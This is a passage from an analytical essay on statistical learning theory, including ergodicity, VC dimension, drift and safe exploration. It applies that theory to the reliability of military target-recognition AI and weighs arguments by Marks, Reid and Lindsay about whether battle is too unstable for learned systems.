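Let $X_t$ be the scene at time $t$, together with its correct label. The sequence $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ is a random process. It is stationary if moving the starting time changes no probability, so that for every length $k$ and every delay $h$

$$(X_1,\ldots,X_k)\quad\text{and}\quad(X_{1+h},\ldots,X_{k+h})$$

have the same joint distribution. Fog followed by snow is then as likely in week 50 as in week 1. Scenes can still depend on one another, as long as the pattern of dependence stays the same over time.

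A stationary process is ergodic if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. An event is invariant if whether it occurs doesn't depend on where in the sequence an observer starts to count. For example, "in the long run, at least half of the frames show snow" is invariant, but "the first frame shows snow" is not. The long-run averages of an ergodic process are therefore the same in every run, with probability 1. *Uniform Convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes under Ergodic Sampling* (Adams and Nobel, 2010) gives an equivalent definition, in which the present and the future become independent, on average, as the gap between them grows.

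The mathematician George David Birkhoff proved the central theorem in 1931. Take any function $f$ with a finite expected value, for instance one that equals 1 when a given recogniser mislabels the scene and 0 otherwise. If the process is stationary, then with probability 1

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(X_t)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\big[f(X_1)\mid\mathcal I\big],$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the collection of invariant events. In words, the average over a single run always settles down, though the value it settles on may differ from run to run. If the process is ergodic, the limit is simply $\mathbb E[f(X_1)]$, the same number for practically every run. One long enough recording then shows the averages of the whole process.

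Fair coin flips are a simple example of an ergodic process. The share of heads tends to one half in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero.

Ergodicity doesn't require independence. Suppose a system receives day and night frames in strict alternation, and a coin toss decides which comes first. The process is stationary, because each frame is equally likely to be day or night, and it is ergodic, because half of every run is day. But the frames are not independent, because anyone who sees one can work out whether any later frame will be day or night.

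An ergodic process can also take a very long time to settle near its long-run averages. Suppose the weather is either clear or snowy. A fair coin toss decides the first day's weather, which then switches with probability $p$ each day. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the process is ergodic and the share of snowy days tends to one half. With $p = 0.01$, a spell of weather lasts 100 days on average, and 1,000 days of records estimate the share of snowy days about as precisely as ten independent days would. With $p = 0.0001$, an average spell lasts 27 years. The theorem still holds, but the share would take longer to settle near one half than any army will keep a recogniser in service.

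### One of two theatres

If $p$ is exactly 0, the weather never changes and the process is not ergodic. The process is also not ergodic if an army tosses a coin to decide which of two theatres to send a system to and then leaves it there, because "every scene comes from theatre A" is an invariant event with probability one half. This process is still stationary, since on every date the system has the same 50% chance of being in theatre A.

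Suppose the recogniser is right 95% of the time in theatre A and 55% of the time in theatre B, and is equally likely to be deployed in either. Its expected accuracy is 75%. Birkhoff's theorem still applies, so accuracy converges in each deployment, but to either 95% or 55%. If the mission requires 70%, the average looks adequate, but half of all deployments fail. More testing in theatre A would not reveal the problem, because it would only measure the 95% more precisely.

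Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, explain that in every stationary process, chance first picks one ergodic process from a collection, and that process then generates the whole run. A run therefore carries information about only one member of the collection, however long it lasts. They argue that a learner should care only about the future of the run it is in, not about an average over alternatives it will never encounter. With that goal, learning without ergodicity requires no more examples. A number that is enough in each of the possible theatres is also enough when the learner doesn't know in advance which theatre it will get.

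This holds only if the training data and the later scenes come from the same run. An army doesn't meet that condition if it collects footage in one theatre and then uses the system in another, as happened when Maven's models went from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

An army could try to have the software identify which theatre it is in. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes* (2008) proves that this can work. Its procedure takes one recording from each of two different stationary ergodic processes and a third recording from one of the two. It assigns the third to whichever of the others is closer, by a distance computed from the recordings, and makes only finitely many errors as all three grow longer. The theorem assumes that the third recording comes from one of the two known processes. The procedure would still assign a recording from a third theatre to the nearer of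 the two, much as a classifier assigns a new vehicle to one of the classes on its list. The problem is far harder without that assumption, because no procedure can reliably decide, for stationary ergodic processes in general, whether two recordings come from the same process.

Knowing the theatre may not be enough either. According to *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014), splitting a process into its ergodic parts doesn't always give the information needed for prediction, but a finer split does. For example, the alternating day and night frames form one ergodic process, so they can't be split into further ergodic parts. If a recogniser is right 90% of the time by day and 50% by night, its long-run accuracy is 70%, but an operator using it at night needs the 50% figure.

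### Choosing a rule from a long run

Birkhoff's theorem covers a single recogniser fixed before the data arrived. In training, developers use the data to choose the recogniser with the lowest error from a vast number of candidates. Some candidates have a low error on that data by luck. To rule this out, the observed error of every candidate recogniser must approach its long-run error at the same time.

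Whether that happens depends on how varied the rules are. One example is the set of rules "call the vehicle a tank if its length is between $a$ and $b$ metres", for all values of $a$ and $b$. These rules can label two vehicles of different lengths in all four possible ways. With three vehicles, no rule can label the shortest and longest as tanks without also labelling the middle one a tank. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way, so the length rules have a VC dimension of 2. A set with a finite VC dimension has limited scope to fit data by luck. One hundred vehicles have about $10^{30}$ possible labellings, but the length rules can produce at most 5,051 of them.

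Adams and Nobel proved that a finite VC dimension is enough under any stationary ergodic process. Let $C$ be the set of labelled scenes that a particular rule gets wrong, and let $\mathcal C$ contain one such set for each rule. Then, with probability 1,

$$\sup_{C\in\mathcal C}\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbf 1[X_t\in C]-\Pr(X_1\in C)\right|\;\longrightarrow\;0 .$$

The fraction inside the bars is a rule's error on the training run and the probability is its long-run error. If the gap is below two percentage points for every rule, the rule with the lowest training error is within four points of the best rule in the set. (The theorem requires a countable set of rules, or one that a countable set approximates well. A network stored in a computer meets this requirement, because its weights have finitely many bits.)

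The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. For independent data, the probability that the largest gap exceeds $t$ is at most $c_1(n+1)^V e^{-c_2 n t^2}$, where $V$ is the VC dimension and the constants don't depend on the process. Under ergodicity alone, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no bound of that kind can hold for every process. In the weather example, no fixed number of days is enough for every $p$, because a small enough $p$ makes it almost certain that all of those days have the same weather.

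A numerical guarantee requires an assumption about how quickly dependence fades, called a mixing condition. The coefficient $\beta(a)$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much knowing the entire past changes, on average, the probabilities of events at least $a$ time steps later. Shalizi and Kontorovich describe a result by Bin Yu that uses this coefficient. If we cut a run into $2m$ consecutive blocks of length $a$ and keep every second block, any probability calculated as if the $m$ remaining blocks were independent is wrong by at most $(m-1)\beta(a)$.

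Suppose that $\beta$ halves every hour and an army has 1,000 hours of video. Blocks of 20 hours leave 25 nearly independent blocks, with an error in the probabilities of about 0.00002. Blocks of 10 hours leave 50 nearly independent blocks, but the error rises to about 0.05. For a guarantee, the army therefore has only a few dozen examples, although the video contains 108 million frames. With two equally likely theatres, $\beta$ never falls below one half, however long the gap, so this method works only when applied to each theatre separately.

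Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for a weaker form of convergence, in which the expected gap shrinks at a common speed for all rules. Adams and Nobel (2014) showed in *Entropy and the Uniform Mean Ergodic Theorem for a Family of Sets* that this convergence holds under every ergodic process with a given distribution of scenes exactly when the family has zero entropy. Zero entropy means roughly that the information per set falls towards zero as more of the family's sets are combined. Every family with finite VC dimension has zero entropy, but so do some with infinite VC dimension.

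### Why no method works for every ergodic process

The best rule in a fixed set may still perform poorly. A more ambitious goal is a universally consistent method, whose error approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve, whatever process generated the data. Several such methods exist for independent data, but Nobel (1999) proved in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes* that none exists for stationary ergodic processes, even when the label is only yes or no.

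His proof draws in part on work about a simpler task, estimating how densely the values of a process are spread between 0 and 1. In *On Density Estimation from Ergodic Processes*, Adams and Nobel (1998) construct, for any proposed procedure, an ergodic process on which it fails. The values spread evenly over the whole interval in the long run, but a run first stays in one half of it for a very long time. Any procedure that works for simple processes must eventually estimate that all the values lie in that half. The run then begins to visit the other half, but it soon settles into a new pattern that again covers only half of the interval, in alternate thin slices. It keeps to that pattern long enough for the procedure to produce another wrong estimate. The cycle repeats forever with finer slices and longer waits, so the estimate never converges.

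Nobel's result is compatible with the theorem on VC dimension, because that theorem guarantees only the best rule in a set chosen in advance, while Nobel's result concerns the best rule of any kind. This broader goal can become achievable if the problem is restricted in advance. Adams and Nobel cite a procedure that estimates the density correctly for every ergodic process if the user knows beforehand how much the density can vary. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) gives a regression method that needs no mixing condition but has no guaranteed rate of convergence. Nobel's theorem implies that such a method must restrict something else about the problem.

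Forecasting is easier when the forecaster sees the true value after each prediction. *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) gives a method for predicting the next value of a bounded stationary ergodic process in this setting. The method's average loss approaches the lowest possible for a forecaster who knows the infinite past. This doesn't contradict Nobel, because the average can still converge if the method predicts poorly for some stretches, as long as they take up a shrinking share of the time. The method needs the right answer after every prediction, which a drone crew will seldom get.

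### Learning without ergodicity or stationarity

*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) asks which processes allow learning at all, rather than assuming a convenient process and asking what a learner can do. The correct label is a fixed function of the scene, $Y_t = f^\star(X_t)$, with no noise. The learner sees the first $n$ scenes with their labels and must label the rest. Learning is universal if, for every possible function $f^\star$, the long-run average loss tends to zero as $n$ grows.

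For a set $A$ of scenes, let $\hat\mu(A)$ be the long-run share of time that the process spends in $A$, or the highest value to which that share keeps returning if it never settles. Hanneke's condition is that

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\mathbb E\big[\hat\mu(A_k)\big]=0$$

for every sequence of sets $A_1\supseteq A_2\supseteq\cdots$ that shrinks to nothing. He proved that universal learning is possible if the process meets this condition, and impossible otherwise.

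An equivalent condition is that, however all possible scenes are sorted into a finite or infinite list of kinds, the long-run share of scenes whose kind has not yet appeared must fall to zero as training goes on. If an opponent rotates five paint patterns in any order, the learner will eventually have seen every pattern that keeps coming back, so the patterns pose no obstacle. If the opponent paints a new pattern for every convoy forever, the share of unseen patterns stays at 100% and the condition fails.

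When the condition fails, Hanneke's theorem rules out only a "universal" guarantee, one that holds for every possible labelling, including those that give each new pattern a label unrelated to all the earlier ones. A recogniser that has learned to rely on the shape of trucks may still correctly label patterns it has never seen.

Processes can meet the condition without being stationary. In one of Hanneke's examples, only two kinds of scene exist, and they alternate in runs that triple in length (2, 6, 18 and so on). The share of either kind keeps swinging between about a quarter and three quarters and never converges, but a learner that has seen both kinds with their labels makes no further errors. All stationary processes also meet the condition, whether or not they are ergodic.

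Familiar methods can fail even where learning is possible. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, learns every noise-free function from independent data, but Hanneke constructed a process that meets his condition and on which the rule keeps making errors. He also showed that when scenes vary continuously, no single rule that stops changing after training works for every process that allows learning. He built a rule that does work for all of them by continuing to update on the unlabelled scenes it processes in use. This supports using recognisers that adapt in the field, but the result depends on $f^\star$ staying fixed. If delivery vans start to carry soldiers, $f^\star$ has changed and the guarantee no longer applies.

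No statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process meets the condition for this guarantee, unless the number of possible scenes is finite. Hanneke therefore assumes that learning is possible.

One of Hanneke's methods learns on every stationary ergodic process when identical images always have the same label, so the learner needs to see an image's label only once. Nobel's proof that no method can learn on every such process doesn't contradict this, because it allows identical images to have different labels. A twelve-pixel blur, for example, may be a tank in some cases and a truck in others. The learner then has to estimate how often each label is right, and the frequencies it observes can mislead it for a very long time.

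Ergodicity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning in general, although some guarantees depend on it. If a process is stationary, ergodicity is exactly the condition that makes the averages of a single run equal the averages of the whole process. For such a process, ergodicity is enough to find the best rule in a set of finite VC dimension, but without a mixing condition nobody can say how much data that takes. It isn't enough to find the best of all rules when labels are noisy. Learning a fixed, noise-free function requires neither ergodicity nor stationarity. Some noisy problems can be solved without even assuming a random process. *Regression Estimation from an Individual Stable Sequence* (Morvai, Kulkarni and Nobel, 1999) shows how to estimate the average response to each input from one fixed sequence of numbers, provided that its long-run frequencies and averages are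 stable and some further conditions hold.

### When the data drift

An army can still learn when the right label or the mix of scenes keeps changing, as long as the change is slow. Bounded drift then replaces stationarity as the assumption. It requires that no rule's error changes by more than a small amount $\delta$ from one example to the next.

Suppose that developers train only on the $w$ most recent independent examples. A small window makes the estimates noisy, and this part of the error shrinks like $c/\sqrt w$, where $c$ is larger for more varied sets of rules. A large window includes outdated examples. The oldest is $w$ steps old, so its relevance may be off by as much as $\delta w$. Leaving out constant factors, the excess error is roughly

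$$\frac{c}{\sqrt w}+\delta w .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, $w^\ast=(c/2\delta)^{2/3}$, and an error at that window of about $1.89\,(c^2\delta)^{1/3}$.

With $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the best window holds about 290 examples and the error is about 0.09. If the drift is ten times faster, at $\delta = 0.001$, the best window shrinks to 63 examples and the error rises to about 0.19. The error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so a tenfold increase in drift slightly more than doubles the error, and halving the error requires drift to be eight times slower.

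Under drift, training on more data can increase error. With $\delta = 0.0001$, training on the last 1,000 examples with equal weight gives an error bound of about 0.13 instead of 0.09, and with 10,000 examples the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. A very large archive such as Ukraine's is still useful, because a network can learn from old footage what vehicles generally look like and then be adjusted with recent footage. But the archive's size is a poor guide to how well a recogniser will perform next month.

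The formula is a rough guide to the trade-off, and its inputs are hard to obtain. The value $c = 1$ is only an illustration, and estimating $\delta$ requires fresh labels. The formula also does not protect against sudden change. If an army repaints all its trucks overnight, $\delta$ for that night is large, and every example in the window is out of date.

### Errors that cannot be undone

In reinforcement learning, "ergodic" has a different meaning. A reinforcement learner, or agent, is a program that tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Researchers usually describe its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The process is ergodic in this sense if the agent can get from any state to any other:

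$$\text{for all } s,s' \text{ there is a policy } \pi \text{ with } \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{reach } s'\mid \text{start in } s)=1 .$$

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an environment as ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". An agent in such an environment can learn by trying everything. Most physical systems aren't ergodic. A crashed robot helicopter can't fly back to where it started, so one bad experiment ends the learning. Nearly all exploration methods at the time still assumed ergodicity.

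The two meanings of ergodicity are related but distinct. In the example of the two theatres, the process fails both definitions because the system can never get from one theatre to the other. The statistical definition concerns whether one run reveals the averages, while the reinforcement learning definition concerns whether an agent can recover from what it has done.

Since perfect safety is usually unattainable, Moldovan and Abbeel require a set probability of return. For example, a policy is safe at level 0.99 if the agent could stop following it at an unplanned moment and still get home with a probability of at least 99%. A single return plan has to achieve this. If an agent knows that one of two paths leads back but can't tell which, a way home exists, but the agent has no plan it can count on. Deciding in general whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it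 efficiently for all large problems. Their method therefore imposes a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but this leaves some safe places unexplored.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the idea to an agent that doesn't know in advance which actions are dangerous. The agent starts with a few actions known to be safe and tries neighbouring ones only if it can infer that they are safe and won't leave it stuck. The inference relies on danger changing gradually from place to place, which is reasonable for the steepness of a hillside but not for a minefield, where a single step can lead from safe ground onto a mine.

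Long-run averages are also a poor guide when errors are irreversible. Suppose each mission carries a 1% chance of an error that nobody can undo, such as a strike on a group of civilians. If missions are independent, the chance of no such error in 100 missions is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A 99% chance of none would require a risk of about 0.01% per mission, a hundred times lower. Every theorem above that guarantees a long-run error of zero would still hold if the system made a thousand fatal errors first, because a finite number of errors has no effect on an infinite average.

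The calculation changes if the missions share a cause of failure. Suppose that the recogniser makes no fatal errors on nine days in ten, but that on the tenth, in unfamiliar conditions, each mission carries a 10% risk. The average risk per mission is still 1%. An army that flies 100 missions in one day has about a 90% chance of no fatal errors, up from 37%, but if it flies them on a day with unfamiliar conditions, it should expect about ten.

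## The argument that battle is not ergodic

Robert J. Marks, an electrical and computer engineer at Baylor University, and Darryn Reid, a scientist at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, use ergodicity to explain why learned systems are unreliable in war. They argue that a learned system needs a stable link between the past it learned from and the future in which it works, and that battle has no such link.

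Neither man concludes that armies should give up on these systems. Marks wants the United States to build lethal AI, and Reid wants researchers to build autonomous machines on different principles.

### Marks's "AI ergodic" problems

Marks (2020), in *The Case for Killer Robots*, a position paper for the Discovery Institute, argues that AI works only on problems he calls "AI ergodic", meaning that past experience can be used to forecast events not yet seen. He credits the writer George Gilder with the idea. The board game Go qualifies because the arrangement of stones changes but the rules stay the same. Forecasting electricity demand also qualifies. But a network that has learned to recognise caterpillars is little use for tracking the butterflies they become.

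Marks expects an opponent in war to disrupt whatever regularity the AI depends on, often cheaply. Protesters in Hong Kong shone pocket lasers into facial-recognition cameras, and the Allies in the Second World War used inflatable and wooden tanks to fool German aerial reconnaissance. Searching for a crashed helicopter is easier because nobody is trying to hide the wreck.

Marks later restated the argument in *The Secret Ingredient for AI*, published by Mind Matters. There he states without qualification that the battlefield is not AI ergodic. His only support is a remark by Bradley Alaniz, a military professor, that neither side in a conflict may understand what it was trying to achieve, even afterwards. The remark concerns war aims, which a drone doesn't need to know to find a target such as a truck.

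Marks still supports developing lethal AI. He argues that advanced technology wins wars and can shorten them, citing Allied codebreaking and the atomic bomb. China, Russia and Iran are pursuing AI, and he doesn't believe a treaty would stop governments that care more about power than peace. He also thinks that fear of a weapon can prevent war, and credits the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, with helping to end the Cold War. He adds that precise weapons can spare civilians of the kind killed in the bombing of Dresden. Finally, some weapons have to act without a human operator, because jamming, deep water or cave walls block the radio link, or because two fighting drone swarms need to react within milliseconds.

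To deal with the limits of AI, Marks recommends human supervision wherever possible, narrow missions that are easier to test, and constant work on countermeasures. Whenever an enemy finds a way to disrupt the AI, its owner has to develop a fix. Marks therefore treats the loss of ergodicity as a continuing problem for anyone who owns AI weapons.

Marks doesn't directly address a difficulty this leaves. Opponents carry out jamming and swarm attacks, so the situations where he thinks autonomy is necessary are often those where he expects someone to disrupt the AI, and no human may be there to notice. Narrow missions are a partial answer. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles has a fairly constrained recognition problem, and Marks quotes a count of more than thirty countries that already have supervised defensive weapons of this general kind. But he also imagines an armed drone searching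 a cave for enemy fighters without a radio link, where recognition is much harder.

### Reid's case against relying on more data

In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments* (2016), a set of slides with speaker's notes, Darryn Reid argues that more data gives more information about a system only under "amazingly restrictive" conditions. The process must be stationary and what he calls regular, so that long samples converge to the averages of the whole process. Yet he says that almost all projects to build supposedly autonomous systems rely on some form of ergodicity.

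Reid argues that without ergodicity, more data does not give more information, and the system passes through "unique transient states", which don't recur. The system may also look predictable for a deceptively long time. He conjectures, without proof, that when a model built on ergodic assumptions is used in a non-ergodic environment, its failures are non-ergodic too. If so, an army couldn't reliably estimate next year's failure rate from this year's failures.

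His main concern is autonomy, which is broader than recognition. He counts a machine as autonomous only to the extent that it can cope with situations nobody predicted, and by that standard he put the number of deployable autonomous systems at "precisely zero". He accepts that a better "electronic eyeball", a term that covers recognisers, may be worth paying for, but calls it ludicrous to think that this would produce autonomy.

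Reid proposes that a machine should first protect itself against unacceptable outcomes, then risk tolerable losses for chances of a large gain. On his slide, he asks whether each of these tasks may be ergodic "even though the overall problem is not". He therefore leaves open the possibility that parts of a battle are predictable enough for ordinary methods.

### Several meanings of one word

Marks says that coin flips are not AI ergodic, because past flips don't help anyone forecast the next one. Coin flips are ergodic in the mathematical sense, and a note in *The Secret Ingredient for AI* explains that they are "mean ergodic" but not AI ergodic. Marks can legitimately coin his own term, but the theorems about ergodic processes don't apply to it.

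Whether a problem is AI ergodic also depends on what someone wants to forecast. Marks gives roulette as an example of a process that is not AI ergodic, since earlier spins don't help a player guess the next colour. Suppose players place a million one-dollar bets on red, on separate spins of a fair wheel with 18 red pockets out of 37. The casino can expect to win about $27,000, and its actual winnings will usually be within $2,000 of that, so it can forecast the total well even though it can't forecast any single spin. An army may likewise be able to forecast how many vehicles a recogniser will mislabel in a month without knowing which ones.

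Gilder's own definition is yet another one. In a passage from his *Gaming AI* quoted by Mind Matters (2020), the "ergodicity assumption" is that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A blurred shape that is a tank 70% of the time and a truck 30% violates this assumption, even if those proportions never change. A recogniser could still learn the proportions and report them as probabilities.

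Reid's notes wrongly give K-systems and Bernoulli systems as examples of non-ergodic systems. Standard theory counts both as ergodic. A Bernoulli system is equivalent to a sequence of independent random draws, such as coin flips. K-systems, named after Andrey Kolmogorov, are a broader class that includes Bernoulli systems. In a K-system, any event that can be determined from the arbitrarily distant past alone has probability 0 or 1. The invariant events in the definition of ergodicity are of this kind, so every K-system is ergodic.

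The slide says only that deterministic K-systems and Bernoulli systems are "strongly unpredictable", which is correct. A system can be deterministic, unpredictable and ergodic at once. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, but any error in the starting value doubles at every step. Someone who knows that value to within a millionth can't say after 20 steps whether the number is above or below one half. Yet for almost every starting value, the sequence spends half its time above one half in the long run.

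Reid's deceptively predictable stretches also occur in ergodic processes. He says their length grows with the logarithm of $n$, presumably the length of the record. The longest run of heads in $n$ coin flips grows the same way, and a million flips typically contain a run of about 19. A biographical note, Reid (2018), lists ergodic theory among his fields, so the mistake may be a slip in notes for a talk.

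Correcting this error changes the argument. More data does give more information about Reid's two examples. A thousand flips of a coin are enough to estimate its bias to within about three percentage points, and 100,000 flips to within about 0.3, but they don't reveal the result of the next flip. Even if battle were ergodic, a weapon could have a well-established average accuracy and still misidentify the vehicle in front of it. Reid makes this point without relying on ergodicity when he says that average performance doesn't matter if an army can't withstand the first failure.

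Economists have had a similar dispute. Hail, in *Uncertainty is central to Keynesian economics*, explains Paul Davidson's view that the economy is non-ergodic. In his view, an ergodic system follows probability distributions that people could in principle discover. According to Voss (2016), O'Donnell objects that this confuses whether numerical probabilities exist with whether a process is ergodic. The earlier example of the coin toss between two theatres supports O'Donnell, because the process is not ergodic even though every probability in it is known.

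Reid's most useful point about uncertainty, which comes from John Maynard Keynes, is that in some situations nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, let alone give them probabilities. A recogniser with a fixed list of classes has this problem whenever a new type of vehicle appears, whether or not the process that produces the vehicles is ergodic.

### How stable the world has to be

If "AI ergodic" means that the past can forecast the future, then systems that learn from the past work only on AI ergodic problems almost by definition. But this doesn't help an army work out in advance which problems qualify. If "ergodic" has its mathematical meaning, the premise that these systems work only on ergodic problems is false, because Hanneke's theorem shows that learning can succeed without ergodicity or even stationarity.

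The mathematical definition doesn't separate war from peace either. Road traffic isn't stationary, because manufacturers bring out new cars and cities rebuild junctions. Marks still calls interstate highways AI ergodic, arguing that they don't change much and almost nobody is trying to make the cars crash. His electricity example has exceptions too. Neural networks forecast demand well on ordinary days but have difficulty with Thanksgiving, because millions of ovens go on at about the same time and there are few earlier Thanksgivings to learn from.

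The features a recogniser uses must keep predicting the right labels for as long as its owner relies on it, which is a weaker requirement than ergodicity. If they stop doing so, good performance is no longer guaranteed, but the recogniser may still perform well. Maven's models kept a 30% success rate in the Philippines without having been trained on similar scenes. The lack of a stable link between features and labels therefore does not prove that learned systems will fail.

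### Parts of battle that stay the same

"Battle" covers many tasks, and some of them depend on things an opponent can hardly change. A navy can repaint a destroyer in a few days but would need years to give it a different hull. Radar waves obey the same physics in every war. These are strong objections to any claim about battle as a whole, although the software can still fail to recognise a stable target, as the American drones' patchy record with Chinese destroyers shows.

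The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a different reason for pessimism in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Lindsay describes AI as an inexpensive way to make predictions, which are useful only with good data and human judgement about what to predict and what to do with the result. Businesses get both from stable institutions, including technical standards, enforceable contracts and shared record-keeping rules. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak. Opponents bluff, and people on the same side often disagree about their goals. Lindsay concludes that the conditions that favour war are bad for AI.

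He supports this with eight conditions for successful automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He argues that war makes almost all of them hard to meet. The main exception is tolerance for error, since armies accept some mistakes.

But the conditions are easier to meet for recognition than for strategy. A vehicle detector has a well-defined input (an image) and output (a label), and needs no long chain of reasoning. Ukraine has also built a very large archive of examples. Feedback is more of a problem, because footage may show whether a drone hit something but seldom shows which vehicles the software missed. The condition that the thing being learned should not change quickly is also hard to meet. Lindsay adds that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will itself undermine this condition.

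Lindsay accepts that war has some institutions. "Anarchy is not absolute," he writes, and he expects automation to work best on tasks with settled procedures, such as logistics and administration. He doubts that "military AI" is a useful category and recommends judging each task separately. Ukraine's experience supports his view that AI depends on institutions, because the Avengers team needed annotators, written labelling rules and a shared platform. But Ukraine built all of this during a war, so a long war can also create the conditions that Lindsay thinks war tends to lack.

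### When change is slow enough to follow

According to the earlier drift calculation, retraining can keep up with slow change and perhaps with moderate acceleration. Marks's call for constant countermeasures assumes something similar. His restatement also suggests that surprises can be forecast in a limited way. Nobody can predict the next invention, but history suggests that inventions will keep coming. An army can likewise expect new disguises and pay for a retraining team before it knows what they will look like.

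How well this works depends on how long the war lasts. Lindsay revives an argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the missile shield that Marks admires. Parnas, who was discussing conventional software rather than neural networks, argued that its designers had to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, some of which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

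The war in Ukraine has lasted for years, long enough to retrain models many times. But in the 2026 war in Iran, the United States struck so many targets on the first day that a disguise that worked only for that day would have mattered a great deal, even if engineers could have beaten it within a week.

Opponents can also change more than their paint, and Lindsay expects them to move the fighting to places and types of target that the AI was not trained on. If recognisers became very good at finding tanks, an army might send its soldiers forward on foot or on motorcycles instead. The tank recogniser would still be accurate, but there would be few tanks for it to find.

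### Human judgement also comes from the past

People learn from experience too, so an argument that rules out learned systems because the future differs from the past might also rule out human judgement. Marks's dummy tanks, for example, fooled German reconnaissance decades before neural networks could interpret photographs, so human analysts were vulnerable to the same trick.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that people cope better than machines with new situations because they can reason towards the best explanation of what they see. They also use rules of thumb from experience, which allow quick decisions under stress but can cause biases and blind spots. Johnson writes mostly about commanders and doesn't compare people with recognition systems on the same images.

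The evidence on recognition gives his reply some support. A human sentry would have wondered why the Marines' cardboard box was crossing a traffic circle. The sentry also knows about boxes, people and practical jokes from life outside the army, so the advantage may come partly from much broader past experience.

People can also learn about a new disguise from a single sentence, such as "the striped trucks are Russian", whereas one expert estimated that a recogniser would need thousands of pictures. This advantage may shrink, because YOLO-World, one of the detectors in the European test, accepts descriptions of objects in words. But it too did poorly on the aerial images. For now, people and recognisers seem to differ only in degree, though the difference can be large.

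### A radar, a tank and a fighter without a uniform

No published test appears to compare the recognition of a radar transmitter, a tank and a fighter in civilian clothes under the same conditions. They can still be compared by asking what links each one's appearance to its label, and what an opponent would have to do or give up to break that link.

A radar has to transmit in order to work. To measure distance, a pulsed radar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. If the interval between pulses is $T$ and the speed of light is $c$, the greatest distance it can measure without confusing one echo with another is

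$$R = \frac{cT}{2}.$$

An interval of one millisecond gives a range of 150 km, and 300 km requires two milliseconds. Designers can get around this limit by varying the interval, but they can't choose pulse patterns freely. The radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the signal must travel to the target and back. The signal reaching a listening enemy travels only one way and weakens with the square of distance, so the enemy can often detect the radar from farther away than the radar can detect the enemy. Israel's Harpy missile, which Marks mentions, homes in on these transmissions.

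An opponent can protect the radar by switching it off, but then cannot use it. The opponent gives up less by changing the pulse pattern or setting up a decoy transmitter. Concluding that a radar is transmitting from a given direction therefore depends on physics, but identifying it as a particular model of air defence radar depends partly on settings that the opponent may keep secret until a war begins. Airports and merchant ships use radar too, so a transmission alone does not identify an enemy.

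A tank doesn't have to transmit anything, but it does need a gun, tracks and heavy armour, so its shape is a fairly stable guide to its label. The recogniser may have learned to rely on the surrounding ground rather than the shape, as the networks trained on radar images partly did, although more varied training data can help with that. An inflatable tank is a harder problem because it copies the shape. A heat-sensing camera might show that it has no warm engine, unless the opponent has put a heater inside.

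A fighter without a uniform may look exactly like a civilian. He is a fighter because of what he does or which group he belongs to, and a single picture may show neither. He needs no disguise, since he is wearing ordinary clothes.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 men in a district are fighters, and that a recogniser flags any man seen with a rifle. If 80% of the fighters carry rifles openly, along with 5% of the other men, who are hunters or are guarding their homes, it flags 80 fighters and 495 civilians. Only 14% of the men it flags are fighters. Once the fighters notice and only 10% of them carry rifles openly, it flags ten fighters and the same 495 civilians, and the share falls to 2%. The recogniser could detect every rifle in both cases and still make these errors, because the pictures don't show which armed men are fighters.

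A human who sees only the same picture as the software can't do much better. People have an advantage when they can draw on other information, such as a neighbour's word or several days of observation. Software could use some of this too, but fighters can change their routines. Johnson warns that algorithms trained on static datasets will add to the confusion when armies use them to track insurgents.

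### The argument without ergodicity

The argument is strongest when stated without the word "ergodic". A recogniser's past performance is good evidence of how it will perform on its next mission only if the features it uses will keep indicating the right labels until someone can detect a change and retrain it. In battle, an opponent gains by changing what those features indicate, can choose when to do so, and has good reason to hide the change. Past performance can't rule this out, because it was measured on scenes from before the change.

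An army therefore needs a separate reason to expect the tie to hold, such as that breaking it would violate the laws of physics, stop the target from working or harm the opponent more than it helps. The reason has to cover the features the recogniser actually uses as well as those a human would choose. Such reasons are fairly strong for detecting a radar transmission, weaker for recognising a tank and almost absent for picking out a fighter in civilian clothes. Where they are absent, a high test score isn't enough to justify relying on the recogniser, however much footage the test used.

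## How far failures can be foreseen by tests and by the system itself

An army can look for a recogniser's failures before use by testing it, and during use with software that warns when an input looks unfamiliar. Simple statistics limit what tests can establish, even when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

### The mix of vehicles in a test

The share of correct alarms falls when targets become rare. If a recogniser flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, 95% of its alarms are correct in a test where half the vehicles are military, but only about 16% are correct on a road where 1 in 100 is.

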